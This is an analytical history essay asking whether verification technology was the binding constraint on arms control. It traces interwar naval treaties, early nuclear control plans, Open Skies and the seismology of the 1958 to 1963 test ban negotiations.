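# Was verification technology the binding constraint on past arms control agreements?

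## What it means to say verification held agreements back

Arms control is cooperation between potential enemies to limit the weapons they build, deploy or use. It includes caps on missiles or warships, bans on whole classes of weapon, and demilitarised zones. Such agreements are uncommon. Jane Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), counts about 225 since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. Some provide for inspectors, while others only require the parties to report on themselves.

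One common explanation for the shortage of arms control agreements is that governments could not check on each other. If neither side can tell whether the other is keeping its word, neither can safely disarm, and an agreement has to wait for a satellite, a seismometer or an inspection procedure good enough to expose cheating. The competing view is that governments sign when they want limits and work out the checking afterwards. The disagreement matters in practice now because people are designing ways to monitor limits on artificial intelligence (AI) before any such limits exist. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on that problem, Mark Daley (2026) warns that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists". Whether the historical record supports this depends on what verification means and what would count as evidence that it held an agreement back.

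### Monitoring and verification

Verification is the whole process of judging whether a party complies with an agreement. Monitoring is the technical part of that process, the collection of evidence about what the party is doing. In *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, Amy Woolf (2011) describes how the process works. The treaty text defines what is allowed, and monitoring systems gather data. Analysts then compare sources and assemble a picture, usually an incomplete one. Political leaders decide whether it amounts to a violation and, if so, how to respond. Woolf calls that evaluation essentially political rather than technical.

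SALT II, a 1979 US–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear forces, barred both sides from changing the throw-weight of an existing missile (roughly, the load it can carry) by more than 5 per cent. In the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Verification* (1985), Allan Krass supposes that instruments could establish such a change with only about 50 per cent confidence. Someone would then have to decide whether an even chance of a violation justifies an accusation.

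The evidence comes from national technical means (NTM) and cooperative monitoring. NTM are a state's own satellites, radars, seismometers and listening posts, which it uses without the other side's help. Woolf points out that the United States and Russia would run these systems even without treaties, because they supply basic intelligence. Cooperative monitoring needs the consent of the inspected state. It includes declared data, sensors on that state's soil, and on-site inspections by foreign or international inspectors. The two categories overlap slightly, since many treaties also commit each side not to interfere with the other's NTM or hide from them.

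Suppose a treaty allows each side 1,000 missile silos, which are reinforced shafts in the ground that hold long-range missiles. Silos are large, fixed in place, and easy to recognize, so analysts can count them in satellite photographs without the host's permission. Now suppose the treaty allows 1,000 warheads instead. Warheads are small and portable, and a photograph of a storage bunker does not show how many are inside. Inspectors would have to visit the bunker to count them, and to be sure that an object is a real warhead, they would also have to measure it. The host would have to permit this, and it has good reason to refuse because the measurements could reveal how the warhead works.

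Past US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties mainly counted missiles, submarines and bombers, and dealt with warheads only indirectly, through agreed accounting rules. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) explains this choice by saying that negotiators worried most about surprise attack, and a warhead in storage cannot be used in one. The difficulty of verifying warheads could also explain the choice, and many other facts in the historical record fit both kinds of explanation.

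### How much is enough

No treaty can guarantee that every violation will be detected. The usual American standard has been adequate verification, which means that a government would detect militarily significant cheating in time to respond. Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, defended the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty to the Senate in these terms. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, quote him as promising "high confidence, not perfect confidence".

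The standard of adequate verification is hard to apply without a political judgement. Krass's chapter *The politics of verification* discusses a proposed ban on producing fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that nuclear weapons need. One proposal would have called the ban adequately verifiable if monitors had a reasonable chance of detecting secret production greater than a tenth of the US stockpile over ten years. That amount, one per cent a year, is unlikely to upset the balance between two very large arsenals, but Krass estimates that it is enough for at least 1,000 weapons. Harold Brown, a former US defense secretary, thought that a president who called this adequate would probably end up on the front page of the *New York Times*.

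Better sensors could reduce the amount of cheating that goes undetected, but people would still disagree about how small that amount needs to be. Krass traces much of the disagreement to military doctrine. People who think nuclear weapons serve only to deter their use can tolerate a fair amount of undetected cheating, because a secure retaliatory force would survive it, while people who think even a modest superiority brings political advantage cannot. The standard can therefore change while the instruments stay the same. Krass notes in a SIPRI study that the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations all reported excellent compliance with the SALT agreements, and that the Reagan administration rejected those agreements on the same evidence.

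### The binding constraint

Verification technology "held back" an agreement, or was the binding constraint on it, if removing the technology's limitations would have been enough to produce the agreement. Testing this claim for a failed negotiation means asking whether the two governments would have signed without those limitations if their rivalry, military plans and domestic politics had stayed the same.

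The claim that verification held an agreement back means different things depending on which obstacle we imagine removing. A more sensitive seismometer removes a technical obstacle, while a guarantee that inspectors will learn only whether the host is complying removes a reason for the host to refuse entry to inspectors who may already be able to find the weapons.

Verification was the binding constraint if, in a particular negotiation at a particular date, adequate verification was missing and everything else needed for an agreement was already in place. This is a narrower claim than saying that verification is necessary or sufficient. Verification is necessary if no government would sign without it. It can be necessary without being the binding constraint, because two governments that both want a weapon will not give it up merely because monitoring has improved. Verification is sufficient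 if agreement follows whenever monitoring is good enough. That is hard to believe, because Krass's 1985 SIPRI study listed a complete nuclear test ban, a ban on testing anti-satellite weapons and a freeze on land-based missile deployments as limits that existing methods could verify, and governments had not agreed to any of them.

Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) offers an unusually explicit counterfactual of this kind, about Iraq before the 2003 invasion. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein feared what inspectors would learn at his palaces and at the office that ran his personal security, because the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. Without that danger, they conclude, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections, Washington would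 have had its assurance, and there would have been no war. The difficulty is in holding everything else unchanged, because the conclusion depends on why Washington sought the overthrow. Coe and Vaynman hold that it did so largely to end the weapons programmes. A reader who thinks Washington wanted Saddam gone regardless can accept all their evidence about the inspections and still reject the conclusion.

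### Four rival answers

Some of the record suggests that better verification technology made agreements possible. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze of their nuclear forces in 1964 but reached a similar agreement, SALT I, in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to improvements in satellite surveillance between those dates. They also conjecture that satellite imagery and electronic eavesdropping help explain why most arms control agreements date from the second half of the twentieth century. This is plausible, although much else changed in those decades, including the arrival of nuclear weapons.

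Other scholars put political will before verification. Political will here means that a government would accept a limit if it could be sure the other side would comply. Podvig and Woolf report that most experts see the INF Treaty and the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) as results of a change in US–Soviet relations that had already begun. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, an article from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, applies the same reasoning to the present: both sides have to be open to a deal in principle before it is worth asking how to enforce one.

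Another possibility is that governments were willing and the methods existed, but access would have revealed too much. Coe and Vaynman formally model this transparency–security trade-off, in which access good enough to show compliance may also weaken the inspected state by exposing its secrets. They cite a 1951 report in which the CIA reasoned that more thorough inspection would make Soviet concealment harder but put more American secrets at risk. The CIA recommended restricting inspections, even though it saw no other way to be sure of Soviet compliance. If this account is right, a new instrument helps only when it works from outside the country or discloses less than an inspector would.

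Finally, verification may have affected what governments limited rather than whether they limited anything. Krass, in a SIPRI study, says negotiators chose the provisions of the SALT agreements because they were easy to verify, and doubts that such a treaty would necessarily slow an arms race. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) make a related point in *Dual Use Deception*, that the harder it is to tell a technology's civilian and military uses apart, the more intrusive monitoring has to be.

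These answers overlap, and Coe and Vaynman's cases lend support to three of them. They do differ in what they lead one to expect.

| What to look for | Technology opened the way | Political will came first | Access revealed too much | Verification decided what was limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay between a new monitoring capability and a treaty | Short | Irregular; treaties follow changes in relations | Short if the instrument works from outside the country, otherwise long | Short, but only for things the instrument can count |
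| Treaties signed without verification | Very few | Some, where neither side sees much to gain by cheating | Few, except where NTM are enough | Few, and on matters of little military weight |
| Verifiable limits that nobody signed | Few | Many | Few, once "verifiable" includes "safe for the host" | Few, since negotiators settle on what they can check |
| Standards of proof as instruments improve | Stay level, so the gap closes | Rise when opponents of a limit need them to | Stay level; the quarrel is over access | Vary by weapon, and steer talks towards the easy ones |

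None of these tests can be applied mechanically. Satellite photography matured in the same years as the US–Soviet détente, so a short delay before SALT I would be expected under both the technology account and the political account. The 2002 Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty contained no explicit verification provisions, but Mayhew and colleagues note that the two sides understood that they could use START's measures. In practice the treaty relied on the older treaty's verification, so it is weaker evidence that political will mattered more than it first appears.

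Rising verification standards are hard to interpret. In a 1985 SIPRI study, Krass observed that the perceived need for verifiability had stayed well ahead of the available methods. Reluctant governments may have kept raising the standard, or verification may have been getting harder because newer weapons, such as cruise missiles, were smaller and more mobile. Deeper cuts can also justify stricter monitoring because, as Coe and Vaynman point out, hidden weapons matter more under a limit of zero than under a limit of a hundred. The best evidence of reluctance is therefore a standard that rises for the same weapon at the same limit.

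### Two ways to misread the record

The political account can't be tested if every signed treaty counts as proof that governments were willing and every failure as proof that they were not. A signature is also poor evidence of will. Podvig and Woolf observe that some treaties merely ratified choices the parties would probably have made anyway. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, for example, restricted missile defences that the US Senate had nearly stopped funding years before and that the Soviet Union had already cut back. Governments also sign for different reasons. John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage over the rival, and argues that the Nixon administration pursued a mixture of them in the same treaty. Evidence of will has to come from other sources, such as internal minutes, budgets, or what a government offered before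 the two sides had settled how to verify it.

The opposite mistake is to take official objections at face value. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* cautions that someone who read only the negotiating records would easily conclude that compliance was by far the greatest obstacle to arms control. Krass calls that conclusion "highly misleading". The Reagan administration said that nobody could verify a ban on anti-satellite weapons, but according to one analysis that Krass quotes, many of its officials opposed the idea of a ban. In the SALT I talks, President Nixon told the chief US negotiator to demand on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed to ban missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads. The negotiator later wrote that Nixon must have known the demand was unlikely to succeed.

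Counting proposals does not solve this problem. In one compilation that Krass cites, 20 of 22 US verification proposals and 6 of 9 Soviet ones included intrusive measures, but the totals do not show how many of those proposals either government expected the other to accept.

Still, it would be wrong to treat every objection as a pretext, because Krass finds genuine concerns about verification in most arms control proposals. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) explains the serious concern that a treaty may encourage cheating if its monitors cannot detect it, and that a government that wrongly believes a threat has gone is unlikely to guard against it in other ways. The main way to tell a sincere objection from a pretext is by how officials behaved. They were probably sincere if they also raised the objection in private and dropped it once the other side had addressed it.

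## 1921 to 1957: naval limits without inspectors and early plans that needed them

In February 1922 five naval powers agreed to limit their largest warships without gaining the right to inspect one another's shipyards. Over the next decade or so, great powers also discussed limits on armies and aircraft but agreed on none. Comparing these cases is a useful early test of whether verification decides what governments can limit, because the weapons differed while the period and most of the countries were the same.

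### Warships

The Washington Naval Treaty mainly covered capital ships, which were warships other than aircraft carriers that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than 8 inches. In practice this meant battleships and battlecruisers. The treaty text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), set these ceilings for each fleet as new ships replaced old ones:

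| | United States | British Empire | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (tons) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Ratio | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Aircraft carriers (tons) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. The United States, Britain and Japan had to scrap the capital ships that were not on an agreed list, and the five powers agreed to start no new ones for ten years, with some exceptions. They met again in London in 1930, and the first article of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (NavWeaps) extended the pause to the end of 1936.

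The parties did have to tell each other when they laid the keel of each new ship, and to declare its planned displacement, length, beam and draft. But nobody had the right to check these declarations on site. Coe and Vaynman describe the naval treaties as having no cooperative monitoring at all, which is slightly too strong, since declared data is a form of it.

Governments could do without that right because a battleship is hard to hide. Shipyards typically built them in the open, and the work took years. (The Washington rules allowed three years between laying a keel and retiring the old ship.) Spies and newspapers would report a forbidden ship long before it could fight, which left rivals time to respond. The British Admiralty wrote in 1932 that there could be "no real doubt as to the facts" about the number of ships or the size of their guns, and Coe and Vaynman report similar statements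 by French and American officials.

Tonnage was harder to check. The treaty counted a ship's displacement without fuel or reserve water for the boilers, so an observer on the quay could not determine it just by looking, and espionage would miss a small excess. The Admiralty accepted this because a large excess would soon be noticed. Its reasoning was close to the later standard of adequate verification.

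Easy monitoring does not explain why the five powers wanted limits. In Japan's case, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, moderates feared the cost of an arms race, and the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that a treaty would also shrink the American fleet.

Good monitoring made naval limits possible, but it could not keep Japan in them. The treaties also ended while battleships were as easy to watch as ever, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the end to political changes in Germany and Japan. The preamble to the 1936 successor treaty, in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, named only the United States, France and Britain. The treaty's new 14-inch limit on guns still depended on the absent powers. According to a copy at the National Library of New Zealand, the limit would go back up to 16 inches if any of the Washington signatories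 failed to accept it by April 1937.

### Armies and aircraft

Armies and air forces were much harder to judge from outside, because much of their strength was in civilian life. A country with conscription could call up trained men at short notice. British officials observed in 1921 that France could draft skilled mechanics into its air force in an emergency, and that every German man of military age was a potential soldier. Factories that made commercial aircraft could switch to military ones. At the Washington conference, the United States ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because nobody could verify where the civilian industry ended. Coe and Vaynman mention that banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, was one way round the problem on land. Outsiders could have checked such a ban fairly easily, but its economic cost might have been enormous.

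Inspectors could have supplied much of the missing information, and the Allies had already used them in Germany. The Treaty of Versailles restricted German forces after the First World War, and the Allied governments chose to check compliance through "constant supervision", which included distinguishing civil from military aviation. They withdrew the inspectors during the 1920s. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the system worked. French officials, who were inclined to be strict with Germany, admitted that it did, and as the supervision wound down, British officials worried about whether they would still be able to see what Germany was doing. This evidence shows what the inspecting governments believed, and it is weaker than a record of the violations that inspectors caught and missed. Germany had also lost a war and could not refuse inspection, so although the case shows that a method existed,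 it is little evidence of whether a country with a choice would accept it.

Britain chose to oppose inspection. In an internal memorandum of 1932, the Admiralty explained that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only as long as other countries did not know. The minister in charge of the navy called the shortage the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised in the Treaty of Locarno to protect France against German attack, and ministers feared that inspectors would show the French how little the promise was worth. The British objection looks sincere, since officials made it to each other in private. American officials similarly worried that Japan would learn too much about US defences in the Philippines.

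That objection was not necessarily what prevented a treaty. Jacobson (1984), in *The Crisis in Arms Control*, points to a more basic dispute at the 1932 League of Nations disarmament conference. France insisted on having larger mobilised forces than Germany, while Germany wanted forces at least close to equal. Inspectors could have told France whether Germany was keeping to a lower limit, but they could not have persuaded Germany to accept one. On the test set out earlier, verification was an obstacle to limits on land forces but not the binding constraint.

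Jacobson also describes a technical problem unrelated to cheating. Countries had different mixes of forces, and negotiators had no agreed way to compare them, such as how many army divisions were worth one aircraft carrier. Battleships were easier to see, and they were also easier to bargain over because tonnage provided a common unit. The interwar record is not enough to fully separate the effects of these two advantages. Another possible explanation is that governments tried to limit only offensive weapons. In an appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman report little support for this in the official records. Governments discussed the distinction, but each tended to argue that the weapons it relied on most were defensive.

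### The first nuclear plans

At the start of 1946, only the United States had atomic bombs. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, was preparing proposals for international control. It took technical advice from a board led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency. The board, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, argued against relying on inspection. Wu (1972) sets out its reasoning in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress.

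Its argument began with the fact that producing nuclear fuel for peaceful purposes and producing material for bombs share many steps. If countries ran their own nuclear industries and merely promised not to build bombs, inspectors would have to follow the material from the mine to the finished product and judge at each stage what it was for. That would take a large staff with as much scientific knowledge as the people they inspected, and the board doubted that good scientists would want what was in effect police work. It expected so many foreign officials to be "as obnoxious to Americans as to any others". Countries that suspected each other would also have a strong reason to start secret programmes of their own.

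The board proposed that an international authority own and run the dangerous activities, starting with the supply of uranium ore, and that countries keep only the safer ones. An inspector who found a country running a dangerous activity on its own would not need to determine its purpose, because the activity itself would be a violation.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to negotiate, presented a revised plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. The authority would own or control the dangerous activities and would license and inspect the rest. Baruch added punishments for violators, and no member of the Security Council could veto those punishments. The system would come into force in stages, and the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were in place.

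Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and only then set up a system to check compliance. In his account for SIPRI, Krass writes that Americans thought a promise to disarm was empty without controls, while the Soviets thought inspection without disarmament was spying. A Soviet ambassador later compared the Western approach to quarrelling over how to store a bearskin while the bear was still alive in the woods. Krass replies that hunters who cannot preserve the skin may be wasting their time shooting the bear.

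The United States and the Soviet Union argued mainly about the veto and about who would give up what first, and neither was waiting for better verification technology. In October 1946 the UN commission's scientific committee reported that it had found no scientific reason to think effective control was technically impossible. The committee did not consider politics, and its Soviet member called the conclusions hypothetical because most of the information came from the United States and was incomplete. Nobody had tried such a system, so the finding did not prove that one would work.

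According to OSTI's *international control*, the Soviet Union abstained when the commission voted on 31 December, on the grounds that the proposal did not prohibit the bomb. The same history describes American officials as equally inflexible, seeing the bomb as a counterweight to Soviet troops in Europe and never considering concessions on the basic plan.

Documents from Stalin's files suggest that Soviet leaders could be flexible about inspection when it helped them in public. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes an October 1946 letter in which Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether. The following month Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, suggested adding "special inspection bodies" to the Soviet proposal, and Stalin approved. In 1947 Moscow went further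 and described an international commission with extensive powers of inspection, but according to Krass it still wanted all nuclear weapons destroyed first.

In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb. Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his weapons either. Gromyko was recalling this some forty years afterwards, but his account fits the dates. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and the UN talks stopped that November.

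Soviet leaders probably feared what inspectors would see. Wu quotes the historian Adam Ulam, who thought the regime's greatest worry was that foreigners would discover how weak the country was after the war. The British had a similar fear of revealing how little they had. But if Gromyko was right about Stalin, Stalin did not intend to comply, so even an inspection system that revealed only whether the Soviets were complying would have failed.

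### What inspectors would have learned

American officials had secrets to protect as well, which is why in 1951 the CIA recommended restricting inspections. Its analysts were considering a scheme in which inspectors would count all the armed forces and weapons of the United States and the Soviet Union, including atomic weapons. The CIA's *Intelligence Implications of a Census and Verification of Armed Forces and Armaments* concludes that the Soviet Union would join in bad faith. The analysts still thought the United States could gain more at first, because the Soviet Union already knew far more about the United States than the United States knew about it. They expected the risk to the United States to grow in later phases, as inspectors reached more sensitive matters.

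Much of what inspectors learned would have been unrelated to compliance. In passages that Coe and Vaynman quote from its body, the estimate lists economic conditions, the quality of weapons, the training of troops and the upkeep of equipment. The analysts expected the United States to gain more of this "collateral" information because Soviet society was so closed. But on atomic research, they expected the Soviet Union to "gain heavily" from detailed inspection.

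Under the CIA's proposed restrictions, inspectors would check the numbers, types and sizes of weapons but not their technical specifications or performance. Research, manufacturing processes and the details of new weapons would also be off limits, and each step would take place in both countries at the same time. The analysts doubted that even these restrictions would work well in practice. The estimate was top secret, so it was not written to impress the public or the Soviet Union, and it is good evidence that fear of disclosure limited the inspections the United States itself could accept.

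### Open Skies

Soviet negotiators became more flexible after the change of leadership in 1953, and by the spring of 1955, according to SIPRI, they had moved considerably towards Western positions on disarmament. Later that year President Eisenhower proposed what became known as Open Skies. The United States and the Soviet Union would exchange complete plans of their military establishments and allow each other's aircraft to photograph their territory freely. The stated purpose was to reduce the fear of surprise attack. The necessary aircraft and cameras already existed, but the Soviet Union refused, calling the flights a cover for spying.

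The objection had substance. Krass cites documents showing that the United States had enough weapons in 1955 to attack Soviet nuclear forces but lacked accurate information about where to aim them. Photographs from Open Skies would have helped to locate the targets. The same documents show that senior American officials feared a Soviet surprise attack, so Krass does not treat the offer as only an intelligence operation. Many people nevertheless believe that Eisenhower's government expected a refusal.

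Open Skies is weak evidence that poor verification held back an agreement, because the proposal did not limit any weapons. The Soviet Union would have had to accept the military risks of being watched, with no reduction in the forces that might use the photographs. In 1957 Moscow also rejected American proposals for inspected limits on nuclear tests and the production of fissile material. The United States later got many of the photographs it wanted from satellites, which did not need Soviet permission.

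## 1958 to 1963: the test ban talks and what seismology could not settle

The Soviet Union rejected the American proposals of 1957, but at disarmament talks in London that year it suggested suspending nuclear tests for two or three years. It also agreed to have monitoring posts on its soil even before the parties signed a test ban. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, call this surprising, since Moscow had until then wanted the ban to come before monitoring.

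Governments were under pressure to act because of radioactive fallout. In 1954, debris from an American hydrogen bomb test had fallen on a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill. In September 1957, the United States carried out Rainier, the first underground nuclear explosion that kept its radioactive products below ground. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons, equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT. Underground testing could largely solve the fallout problem, but without escaping debris, other countries had to rely on the shaking of the ground to detect a well-contained test from a distance.

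### Detecting an explosion

An underground explosion sends out several kinds of seismic wave. The fastest is the P-wave, a pulse of compression that travels through the Earth's interior much as sound travels through air. If enough stations record when the P-wave arrives, seismologists can work out where it started.

Weak signals are hard to use because the ground is never completely still. A station in Alaska picked up a signal from the Rainier test 3,700 kilometres away, but its record for that day contained many others of about the same size. Around ten earthquakes a day produce waves comparable to Rainier's. Analysts therefore have to work out which signals at different stations came from the same event before they can locate it.

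P-waves are weak or missing in a "shadow zone" between about 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres from the source, because a layer of the upper mantle spreads them out, but they become stronger again farther away. A government without stations inside the Soviet Union had to rely mostly on signals recorded beyond this zone.

### Telling it from an earthquake

Some earthquakes are easy to recognise. Nobody can drill tens of kilometres down to place a bomb, so a deep event must be natural. An event under the open ocean is also very unlikely to be a test, especially if instruments in the water detect no explosion. Richards and Zavales cite later work in which depth and location were enough to identify 90 per cent of events of magnitude 4.5 or more as earthquakes.

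For the remaining seismic events, the experts of 1958 relied on first motion, the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, so the ground should first move up at every distant station. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, pushing the ground in some directions and pulling it in others, so it should first move down at some stations. A clear downward first motion at even one station therefore rules out an explosion, but upward first motions at a few stations could come from either an explosion or an earthquake.

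In practice, the P-wave often emerges so gradually from the background noise that nobody can tell which way the ground moved first. Western experts also pointed out that a government running its own stations could reverse the recorded direction by switching a few wires. A much better method compares P-waves with the slower waves that spread over the Earth's surface. For P-waves of the same size, earthquakes produce surface waves more than six times larger, on average, than explosions do. Seismologists worked this out in the early 1960s, too late to affect the talks.

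### Yield, magnitude and decoupling

Seismologists estimate the yield of a test from its magnitude, a logarithmic measure of the size of the waves. An increase of one unit means waves ten times larger. For a typical explosion in wet volcanic rock at the Nevada Test Site, a formula from 1981 relates magnitude *m* to yield *Y* in kilotons:

m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y

For a 5-kiloton test, log₁₀ 5 is about 0.70, so the magnitude is 3.92 + 0.57, or about 4.5. At the main Soviet test site, in eastern Kazakhstan, the formula is m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y, which gives about 5.0 for the same yield. The magnitudes differ because some rock converts more of the explosion's energy into seismic waves, and because waves weaken more along some paths than others.

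A tester could make the signal much smaller by decoupling, which means firing the bomb in a large underground cavity. A bomb packed tightly into rock melts and crushes its surroundings. In a big enough cavity, most of the energy goes into raising the gas pressure, and the walls flex without breaking. *The Case for U.S. Ratification of the CTBT* (2009), an article supporting a comprehensive test ban, mentions a 1966 American test in which decoupling reduced the signal by a factor of 70. Critics of a ban concluded that a 70-kiloton test could look like a 1-kiloton one. By the same reasoning, a 5-kiloton test would look like one of about 70 tons.

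| Approximate magnitude of a 5-kiloton test | Nevada | Eastern Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|
| Packed into rock | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Decoupled by a factor of 70 | 3.0 | 3.6 |

The lower row is rough because it applies the formulas to a very small apparent yield. But a drop of this size matters a great deal. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so analysts would have many more events to sort through.

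Decoupling is difficult in practice. The 2009 article cites an estimate that the cavity for the 70-kiloton test would have to be 200 metres across and a kilometre underground. Nobody has built one that size. The necessary volume grows in proportion to the yield, so a 5-kiloton test at the same depth would need a cavity about 80 metres across. The tester would have to dig it in secret and keep radioactive gases from leaking out.

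### The experts in Geneva

The Soviet and American governments disagreed about the purpose of technical talks. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, at first refused them because he considered a test ban a political matter. President Eisenhower replied in April 1958 that technical studies were "necessary preliminaries" to a political decision. According to Richards and Zavales, the Soviets took this to mean that a treaty would follow, while the Americans intended to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

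The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Rainier was still the only underground nuclear test for which the experts had data. They designed a network of monitoring stations, or control posts, whose size depended mainly on how small an underground explosion it had to identify:

- The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 posts, spaced to pick up the sound of tests in the atmosphere. It thought existing earthquake stations could take care of underground tests.
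- Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events equivalent to 1 kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. They assumed that five stations had to see the first motion of each event.
- William Penney, the head of the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. He expected this network to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more.

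The conference recommended a system based on Penney's. *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes the conference report's estimate that between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year on the continents would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. Inspectors would have to search 40 to 80 square miles for each one. The experts did not settle which suspicious events had to be inspected. Western delegates wanted to inspect all of them, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for each member.

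### New data and less confidence

Formal negotiations began on 31 October 1958, and the three nuclear powers stopped testing soon afterwards. That October, the United States had carried out more underground tests in the Hardtack II series. In January 1959, its negotiators told the Soviets that the results were discouraging. The Americans now expected the Geneva network to identify 90 per cent of events only at yields of about 20 kilotons or more, four times the yield the experts had agreed on.

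Carl Romney, a seismologist for the US Air Force, told Congress that probably 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year resembled 5-kiloton explosions, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. By the early 1970s, it was clear that the true figure for those two countries was close to zero. Romney had overestimated the number of earthquakes and underestimated what a network could detect. Richards and Zavales list this among the cases where technical advice to policymakers turned out to be badly wrong.

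Soviet and American scientists argued over the new data in Geneva in late 1959. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* describes how they used the same explosions to derive different formulas relating seismic magnitude (M) to explosive yield (Y). The Americans used all the stations and got M = 3.65 + log Y. The Soviets left out readings from the shadow zone and from the smaller explosions, recalculated some magnitudes, and got M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y.

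For a 1-kiloton test, the American formula gave a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet formula gave 4.2. The American formula implied that 25,000 earthquakes a year were larger than such a test, while the Soviets' final estimate was 3,000. The later Nevada formula gives a magnitude of 3.92, about halfway between the American and Soviet magnitudes. That comparison is only approximate because the delegations also disagreed about which magnitude scale to use.

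Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality. He found no evidence in the official records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, or that Washington had instructed the Americans to disagree. The data were uncertain enough for both sides to reach the conclusions they preferred without lying.

The theory of decoupling caused even more trouble. At the suggestion of Edward Teller, a weapons physicist who opposed a test ban, Albert Latter and others at the RAND Corporation had calculated that testing a bomb in a large underground cavity might weaken its seismic signal by a factor of as much as 300, so a 300-kiloton test could pass for a 1-kiloton one. Latter also opposed a ban, but Hans Bethe, one of its leading American supporters, helped him present the theory in Geneva. Bethe's involvement is good evidence that the physics was not merely a pretext.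 He later recalled that the Soviets "seemed stunned", because presenting the theory implied that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale.

It was much less clear whether anyone could put the theory into practice. In 1959 a US government panel thought a tenfold reduction more likely, and experiments with chemical explosives in 1960 supported the theory but suggested a factor below 300. When the United States planned a cavity for a test of just 0.1 kilotons, it expected to need a year and $3.2 million. By 1965 it had spent more than that and had not started the cavity.

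### From twenty inspections to seven

In February 1960, the United States proposed a treaty that would ban underground tests only above magnitude 4.75, which American experts equated with about 20 kilotons. Inspectors would visit the Soviet Union about 20 times a year. In March, the Soviet Union accepted the threshold but not the number of inspections, and insisted on a moratorium on smaller tests. Neither side knew that the threshold would have been much stricter at the main Soviet test site, in eastern Kazakhstan, than in Nevada. By later formulas, magnitude 4.75 corresponds to about 2.5 kilotons in eastern Kazakhstan and about 10 in Nevada.

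The moratorium ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union began a large series of tests, and the United States followed. That December, seismic stations as far away as Japan and Sweden recorded Gnome, a 3-kiloton American explosion in New Mexico. Its signals were stronger than those of an earlier 5-kiloton test in Nevada. But seismologists calculated its depth as 130 kilometres, when it was about 350 metres, so they would have classed it as an earthquake. Their estimate of its location was also so far off that inspectors would have searched the wrong area under a Soviet proposal to limit each inspection to 200 square kilometres.

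Other research was more encouraging. In 1962, better earthquake records reduced the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. The United States also wanted fewer inspections and dropped the magnitude threshold.

| Annual inspections in the Soviet Union | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| March 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| Early 1962 | 12 to 20 | 0 |
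| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |
| Early 1963 | 7 | 3 |

The Soviets returned to their offer of two or three inspections after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, partly because of a misunderstanding. Arthur Dean, the chief U.S. negotiator, had spoken informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* reports that the Soviets then believed the United States would accept two to four inspections. Dean maintained that he had said eight to ten, and an aide supported him. A Soviet contact later told the American editor Norman Cousins that President Kennedy's science adviser had also said two or three would be enough. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Soviet leaders felt that the Americans had "hoodwinked" them.

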